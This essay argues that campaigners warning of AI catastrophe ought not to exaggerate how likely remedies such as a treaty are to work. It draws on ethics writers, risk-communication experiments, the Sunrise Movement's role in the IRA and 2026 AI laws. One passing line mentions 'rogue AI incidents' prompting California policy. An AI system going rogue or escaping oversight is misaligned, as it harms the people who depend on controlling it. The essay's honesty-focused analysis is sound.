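According to Lepoutre, deception can undermine people's control over their own lives in three ways: it can make them reason from worse evidence, lead them to choose actions that do not serve their goals, and turn them into tools for someone else's goals. In Lepoutre's example, Anthony Fauci, then a leading US health official, deliberately played down the benefits of masks, partly because of the shortage in early 2020. As a result, people who mainly wanted to avoid infection were less likely to protect themselves.

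A speaker who exaggerates a remedy can do the same kind of harm. Suppose a mother spends her Saturdays on a treaty campaign because she believes it will save her children. If she knew how poor the odds were, she might rather spend that time with them.

Lepoutre answers that some deception serves the goals of the people deceived. Few people object to a lie that gets them to their own surprise party. The mother wants her children to survive, so she might forgive a campaigner who exaggerated to get her help. But this argument works only if campaigning is a good way to protect her children, all things considered. She also has other goals, and the campaigner doesn't know how she would weigh them.

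She has not properly agreed to the costs, either. Campaigners ask people for time and money, and some ask them to change jobs or risk arrest. People can agree to such sacrifices only if they know roughly what they are likely to get in return. Moore recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90 per cent of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared, without evidence, that patients would kill themselves, and some thought treatment was futile. Patients who didn't know they were dying could not decide how to spend the time they had left.

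Exaggerating the odds of success is less wrong when the request is small, since people need little information to decide whether to write a five-minute letter. But campaigns often start with a letter and ask for more later, when the listener has already accepted the exaggerated odds.

The campaigner could also say that everyone knows campaigners exaggerate, so listeners who turn up have accepted it, as they do with advertisers. But listeners who know this will discount what she tells them, and ending C will hardly raise their perceived efficacy. She can gain much from exaggerating only if they don't know, and then they haven't accepted it.

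### What deception takes from the public

Voters have to decide what to do about AI as well as whether to write letters. If they believe a treaty is coming and will keep AI under control, they may see less need for strict domestic rules, safety research or emergency plans. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that expert advice can do more harm than good when it makes decision-makers too confident.

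Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, discuss a case in which scientists probably did not mean to mislead. The UN's climate panel published incomplete projections of sea-level rise because the melting of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets was so uncertain, and some readers may have underestimated the danger. The three writers propose five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They think some of these matter in themselves, while others are means to an end that scientists can trade off against one another. They call honesty "intrinsic to science", in a line that Lepoutre quotes.

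Campaigners may find this naive, because a scrupulous campaigner is at a disadvantage if AI companies exaggerate how safe their products are. But if campaigners and companies both say whatever helps their side, the public can't learn from either of them. Moore quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says that economists discuss the drawbacks of trade agreements freely among themselves but keep quiet in public, so as not to give "ammunition to the barbarians". Yet voters whose factory might close had a particular interest in hearing about those drawbacks.

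The exception is also difficult to confine to people with good judgement and a good cause. Suppose the head of an AI company believes that if the public panics, the government will hold back her careful company and a reckless rival will build dangerous AI first. She doubts her safety methods will work, but announces that they will. She too is making an unsupported efficacy claim to prevent a catastrophe. A campaigner who uses ending D can say she has misjudged the situation, but can't object to her principle.

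Lepoutre's answer is to take the decision away from the speaker. For scientific panels, a committee of policy advisers or randomly chosen citizens could check in private whether a falsehood serves an acceptable purpose, and expose it if it doesn't. This is a serious proposal, since such a committee would probably reject the AI executive's announcement. But campaigners have no such committee, and ending D would probably fail the test too.

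Another problem is that well-leading, as Moore points out, has no chance of working if the speaker tells the audience about it. The need for secrecy doesn't by itself make it wrong, because police forces openly admit to using undercover officers without saying who they are. But undercover work doesn't require people to believe everything an officer says. If a campaign group announced that it sometimes overstates its case for good reasons, people would have grounds to doubt all its claims, including those about the danger.

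### What writers on AI risk say

The best-known discussion of hopelessness among people who worry about AI began on 1 April 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published a post announcing a new strategy of "Death with Dignity". The date and title were partly a joke, but his pessimism was serious. He thought humanity's chances were so poor that doubling them would take them "from 0% to 0%", which makes it hard to keep trying. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains that when no option has a decent chance of working, people often do nothing, even if one option is better than the rest.

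Yudkowsky's solution was to keep his estimate of humanity's chance of survival and change the goal. He argued that people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the chance of survival, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit to their logarithm in base 2. Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent adds about one unit, and so does raising it from 50 to 67 per cent. This measure lets someone working on a nearly hopeless problem see that she is making progress.

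The trick does not require anyone to believe anything false. From a given starting point, the plan that most raises the chance of survival also most raises the logarithm of that chance, so the new goal changes how much an improvement seems to matter but not which plan is best.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish replied that the phrase was depressing because it reminded people of terminally ill patients who accept death. Ladish preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which unlikely draws, or "outs", could still win, and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish thought this amounted to the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but would motivate more people. Ladish mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

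Commenters objected that card players know what is in their deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A person who wrongly thinks she has found the only way for humanity to survive may do something reckless, and a few such people could do serious damage. A false efficacy claim carries the same risk, because it can convince someone that one action is humanity's best chance.

Yudkowsky and Ladish disagree about what to hope for, but both think people should face the odds. Yudkowsky asks people to go on "mentally living in the world you think is reality", and Ladish's ideal player knows that she will probably lose. Both were writing for people who already cared a great deal about AI risk, so their methods may do little for someone hearing the warning for the first time.

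Groups that address the wider public also oppose deception, partly for practical reasons. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI describes its communications work as a means to its policy goals, and says that being candid and honest "tends to be a good default", which leaves room for exceptions. If MIRI were honest only because honesty works, evidence that ending D works better would be a reason to use it. Someone who thinks listeners have a right to the truth would need a much stronger reason to do so.

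### When a truthful message would do nearly as well

In a 1989 interview, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind". He said scientists should mention all their doubts, but they also want to prevent a disaster. To win the public's attention, they have to offer "scary scenarios" and simple statements. Critics often quoted this as advice to exaggerate. Schneider complained in 1996 that they nearly always left out the last line, in which he hoped scientists would be both effective and honest. He rejected the idea that the end justifies the means and recommended metaphors that express both urgency and uncertainty, along with longer writings for anyone who wants the details.

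If Schneider's hope is realistic, most of the case for deception disappears. Suppose, as in the previous section's calculation, that ending B gets 240 people out of 1,000 to write letters and ending C gets 264. The doctor in Plato's comparison has no reason to prescribe a dangerous drug when a safe one works nearly as well. A speaker who feels obliged not to leave people helpless can meet that obligation with ending B, which gives them something to do. John's rule forbids ending C whatever the numbers. Lepoutre permits deception for the sake of better understanding, so the 24 extra letters would not count in favour of ending C, and people understand their situation better after ending B.

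Only the consequentialist might still choose ending C. On the earlier figures, with a full unit of good from each letter and 12 units of other work lost, ending C comes out ahead when

24 − 12 − (chance of exposure × 100) > 0

so the chance of exposure must be below 12 per cent. If each letter does only half a unit of good, the extra letters are worth 12 units and the lost work cancels them out, so ending C can never come out ahead.

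This calculation gives no weight to deception. A speaker who chooses ending C misleads up to 1,000 people to gain 24 letters, or about 42 people for each letter, and anyone who thinks the deception matters will want a larger gain. The figure of 24 letters is also invented, and the gain may not exist. Nobody has compared endings B and C in an experiment on AI, and in the British vaccine experiments the more confident announcements were at first no more persuasive than the cautious ones.

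## What can a truthful message say about efficacy?

A speaker who expects an AI catastrophe can still truthfully tell listeners what to do, what similar actions have achieved, and how the danger would change if governments acted. But she can't truthfully say that the action will probably prevent the catastrophe. Probable prevention is usually the main efficacy claim in a message about condoms or vaccines, so a speaker on AI has to rely on the other three claims.

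### Naming the action

Claims about self-efficacy are the easiest to make honestly, because a speaker can truthfully tell people they are able to write a letter without knowing whether it will work. "Write to your representative" leaves listeners to find out who that is, what to ask for and how long it will take. A more useful message would include the web page that lists representatives, one specific request, and an estimate that the task takes about ten minutes. The speaker should time the task first, because telling people it takes ten minutes when it takes an hour would be a false claim about efficacy.

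Clear instructions probably won't be enough. Bigsby and Albarracín found that statements about self-efficacy added nothing measurable to a fear appeal, and many people seem to hold back because they doubt that acting would work. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, cite a survey in which 28 per cent of registered American voters said they would contact officials about climate change, but only 8 per cent had done so in the past year. When the three researchers asked 500 young adults why they had not pushed for policy change, the most common answer was that it would make no difference.

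Wording can also help. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026), the Facebook trial of climate messages, found instructions more effective than requests, though the messages worked better in some cities than in others. An instruction contains no forecast, so a pessimist can truthfully give one, provided she thinks the action might do some good. Goldwert and colleagues suggest putting demanding requests first and making fewer of them, because their participants did less as the tasks went on.

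### What a letter is known to do

A letter can reduce the danger from AI only if the representative notices it and votes differently, a law or treaty passes, governments enforce it, and the rules make AI safer. The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the later ones. Page and colleagues cite experiments, all below the national level, in which messages from citizens changed how legislators voted. In another experiment, legislators changed their votes after learning what their constituents thought.

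A speaker can therefore say that hearing from voters has changed some legislators' votes. She would need separate evidence to say that pressure from voters will produce a treaty, and further evidence to say that a treaty would keep AI under control.

Saying that an action will achieve an early step may persuade people less than saying that it will protect them from the danger. Bigsby and Albarracín counted a message as supporting the remedy if it explicitly said that the recommended action leads to the expected result. "Your letter will show your representative that a voter cares about this" arguably meets that definition. But in most of the health messages they analysed, the expected result was protection from the danger, so the larger effect they found for messages supporting the remedy may not apply to a claim about a representative's attention.

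### The Sunrise Movement as a test case

Precedents are the usual way to support collective efficacy, and the most successful exercise in the climate megastudy used one. Participants read that the youth-led Sunrise Movement "managed to advance climate policies through the IRA", the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which is the largest climate law in American history.

Sunrise claimed credit for the IRA in its statement *Without the GND, There Is No IRA* (2022), which argues that the act would not exist without the Green New Deal, the more ambitious programme the group had campaigned for. The statement also calls the act a "forced compromise" with oil lobbyists. Meunier, writing from outside the movement, similarly concludes in *How youth-led climate movements played a role* that the act would very probably have failed without the mobilisation of young Americans. Meunier relies on press articles,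 videos and official sources, which can show what activists did and when, but not what Congress would have done otherwise.

Others give the movement less credit. The Nation's *We Can Thank Green New Dealers for the Inflation Reduction Act* quotes the commentator Matt Yglesias, who wrote that the act owes the Green New Deal "relatively little". The article concedes that the act contains the investment activists wanted but not the standards or the justice measures, but it argues that the movement made clean-energy spending something Democrats had to pass. NRDC's *With the Inflation Reduction Act, Congress Takes a Monumental Step* points to two Senate elections in Georgia, which gave Democrats a realistic chance of a majority for climate legislation. It also partly credits the youth movement with putting climate at the centre of the government's agenda. These explanations overlap, because young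 activists also worked to turn out voters.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that Sunrise helped put climate spending on the agenda, but does not establish that the act would have failed without the group. "Managed to advance" can mean either, and a reader who wants to know whether activism works will probably assume the stronger claim.

On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed a law that scaled back some of the act's clean energy tax incentives, as the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* explains. Nuclear and geothermal energy kept many of theirs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025). C2ES's *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025) cites a projection that the changes will raise American emissions by 470 million tons, or 7 per cent,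 by 2035. The Roosevelt Institute's *Where America’s Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) concludes that the new law alone did less damage than it could have, but that it and other policies have pushed emissions goals further out of reach.

Goldwert and colleagues submitted their paper four days before Trump signed the law, so their participants did not read an outdated claim. A campaigner who copies the message today would be passing one on. An accurate version might read:

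"Young campaigners helped make climate spending a higher political priority, and in 2022 Congress passed the largest climate law in American history. Passing it also required two election wins in Georgia, and Congress cut the law back in 2025."

Even a law that survives may do less than its supporters hoped. The Tax Foundation, which supported ending the act's electric car credits, argues that most people who received them would have bought the car anyway. This dispute is about the last step, whether the law reduces the danger, and a speaker who mentions only that the law passed has not addressed it.

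### Facts and fiction about the same law

Page and colleagues tested how audiences respond to a careful account of the act. They recruited about 6,000 Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change but did not know that the government had made progress on it. Some watched a video that presented the act as a major advance after years of advocacy. The video ended with the message that the country needed further major cuts in emissions.

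The video barely strengthened people's belief that the government responds to citizens (by 0.07 standard deviations) and did not lead them to do more. This is discouraging for truthful speakers, but the video was mostly about emissions and policy and included little about what campaigners had done.

Half of those who saw the video then watched an openly fictional five-minute cartoon. A young woman called Annie loses her dog in a heatwave and recruits thousands of people for a climate march, which helps force the government to act. The cartoon strengthened the same belief by a further 0.5 standard deviations. It raised donations to climate lobbying groups by 19 per cent and made people 54 per cent more likely to look for information about marches. Strong effects remained one to four days later, in a survey that participants did not know was connected to the experiment. But the large change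 in belief had no detectable effect on how many people tried to email Congress.

A speaker who labels a story as fiction tells no lie, but the story can still mislead. Viewers of Annie's march came away with more faith in governments, although a fictional march is not evidence about real ones. If governments do respond to marches, the story helped viewers believe something true, but if governments don't, it misled viewers much as ending C would. A pessimist who uses such a story should therefore also describe a real case and its limits.

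### Two AI cases from 2026

The first case is an Illinois law, SB 315. In April 2026 OpenAI supported a different state bill, SB 3444, which would have limited lawsuits over catastrophic harm from AI (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). In May the company told the state Senate that it did not support that bill's liability shield (Capitol Fax, 2026, *It's just a bill*). OpenAI, Anthropic and AI safety organisations backed SB 315, a much stronger bill, and the governor signed it in July. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the act requires large developers to disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks and to hire independent auditors, the first audit requirement in a US state AI law.

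A speaker can truthfully say that a state passed this law and that leading companies ended up supporting it, but not that public pressure changed OpenAI's mind. The company says it had been silent about the shield and never endorsed it. Experts had also told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so OpenAI may simply have abandoned a losing bill. Most of the new law's provisions take effect in January 2027, so no one can yet have measured its effect on the danger.

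The second case is about data centres. Two days after voters backed efforts to restrict them in the November elections, OpenAI announced new commitments to local communities. *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil, 2026) lists limits on secrecy agreements with public officials and a promise to pay the energy infrastructure costs of future centres that the company owns and operates. The timing suggests that the votes mattered but does not prove it, since a company may plan such an announcement for months. The commitments also concern bills, noise and water, so they show at most that OpenAI will give way on matters that cost it some money, whereas a treaty would require it to give up its most advanced work.

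California offers a precedent closer to catastrophic risk, but little of it can be credited to letters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, then revived parts of it in September 2026 amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that followed in November, which include state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency but are not yet law. A treaty would need the national government, and Congress had stalled on AI safeguards in September, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

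### Conditions, ranges and probabilities

A conditional claim lets a pessimist describe a remedy without predicting that anyone will adopt it. Suppose a speaker puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent without a treaty and 10 per cent with one, and gives a treaty a 5 per cent chance. Her overall estimate of the risk is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.5%

She can honestly say "I think a treaty would halve the risk", even though she expects the risk to stay almost where it is. But a listener who hears only this may assume that a treaty is fairly likely, so she should add that she puts its chance at about one in twenty. If a large campaign could raise that chance to 7 per cent, the overall risk would fall only slightly, to 19.3 per cent.

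The condition also needs care. "If nobody builds such systems, nobody can lose control of them" is certain, but governments would have to do a great deal to meet the condition. "If governments sign a treaty, the risk will fall" has an easier condition but is less certain, because some governments might cheat. A speaker who switches between the two claims can make a remedy sound easier and more reliable than it is.

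Page and colleagues asked people how likely a climate bill would be to pass if 2 per cent of Americans contacted their representatives, and how likely if 10 per cent did. The difference between the two answers measures how much people think extra pressure achieves. A campaigner could tell listeners what they need to know by answering the same question about an AI treaty, though any answer would be a guess.

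It is easier to find a range of expert opinion on the danger than on the remedy. A speaker who presents Hinton's and Amodei's estimates as the range of expert opinion leaves out people such as Ng, who strongly disagree with them. It would be more accurate to say that experts disagree, and that some prominent ones put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

Experiments have found that audiences barely mind a numerical range around a statistic, and that they judge speakers only slightly less favorably for reporting disagreement among experts. But those experiments mostly measured trust and did not test whether people will act on a conditional claim about a treaty, or after hearing that success has a one in twenty chance.

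### The overstated ending, rewritten

Ending C, the overstated promise of a treaty, makes three claims in its first sentence, and each needs a different correction.

| Ending C | Truthful version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Governments banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs," | "Governments have banned blinding laser weapons and CFCs by treaty, but companies and countries expect to gain far more from AI." | The precedent is real, but AI is a harder case. |
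| "and they will do the same with AI" | "A treaty on AI is possible, though I think the odds are poor." | The speaker has no basis for a promise. |
| "if enough of us ask." | "Hearing from voters has changed how some legislators vote, but nobody knows whether it can produce a treaty." | The evidence covers votes below the national level. |
| "Write to your representative." | "Write to your representative this week and ask for treaty talks. It takes about ten minutes." | The original gave no request, date or time needed. |

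Ending B is also truthful, but a speaker who uses it says only that nobody can promise a treaty. Listeners may infer that a treaty is fairly likely. If she privately thinks the odds are poor, she conveys her view better by saying so.

The new version has 68 words instead of 24, which is too long for a placard. But most of the extra words are evidence, which a speaker can move to a leaflet or a web page. The placard could read "A treaty on AI is a long shot. Ask your representative to try", which has 13 words and makes no promise.

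### When the speaker knows of nothing that would help

The rewritten ending still assumes that a treaty has some chance and that letters might contribute to it. A speaker who thinks her listeners can do nothing to reduce the danger has no response efficacy to offer, and she should expect her warning to motivate people less.

It is hard to say how much less, because there is little evidence on outright discouragement. Bigsby and Albarracín found only eight comparisons, with 543 people, in which a message said both that the action was difficult and that it might not work. The estimated effect of combining the two was negative (−0.24), but the interval ran from −0.62 to 0.13, so there may be no effect.

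The lost letters matter only if the speaker is wrong. She can allow for that by telling listeners that other informed people disagree: "I don't know of anything that would help. PauseAI thinks a treaty could, and you can read its case." She is then reporting someone else's hope without pretending to share it. This would mislead people only if she hid her own view, or implied that the hopeful people are more numerous or better informed than they are.

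She can also ask for help finding a remedy. An engineer or a diplomat may see an option she has missed, and "I'd like you to look for one, though you may not find it" is an honest request. This request offers less to someone without relevant skills or spare time.

Some reasons for acting don't depend on success. A person may want to object publicly to a risk that companies are imposing on her children, whether or not the companies listen. She may also enjoy campaigning with other people. Meunier quotes a young climate activist who found it easy to turn up "when you know you're doing it with your friends". But a speaker who thinks a campaign is futile should say so before recommending it for the friendships, since people may assume it is also useful.

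Speakers can also choose more carefully whom to warn. A student deciding between careers may need the speaker's honest estimate even if no career would prevent a catastrophe. A stranger with no decision to make may gain little from hearing it, but anyone who asks directly should get a truthful answer.

People who hear the warning may need help with the fear itself, a problem climate campaigners already face. Meunier cites a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which 84 per cent were at least moderately worried about the climate and more than half felt powerless and helpless. Those who thought their governments were responding inadequately were more distressed, and distress also correlated with feeling betrayed. These findings are correlational, but they are a reason to be wary of comforting people with promises they may later see broken.

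Support for coping can avoid promises altogether. A speaker might say:

"This is frightening, and you don't have to think about it every day. It may help to talk to someone you trust. If it is keeping you from sleeping or working, it's a good idea to see a doctor."

A speaker can say all of this without predicting what AI will do. "People always find a way" is a prediction, and she would be lying if she said it while expecting catastrophe. "Nobody knows what will happen" is literally true, but it would mislead people if she were 95 per cent sure of catastrophe.

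In Witte's terms, such advice helps with fear control, which health campaigners treat as a failure because their audiences could be reducing the danger instead. Listeners who have no way to reduce the danger lose nothing by calming down. Shreedhar and colleagues suggest that collective action may relieve climate anxiety, so a speaker could mention a local group as a source of company, as long as she is frank about what she thinks the group can achieve.
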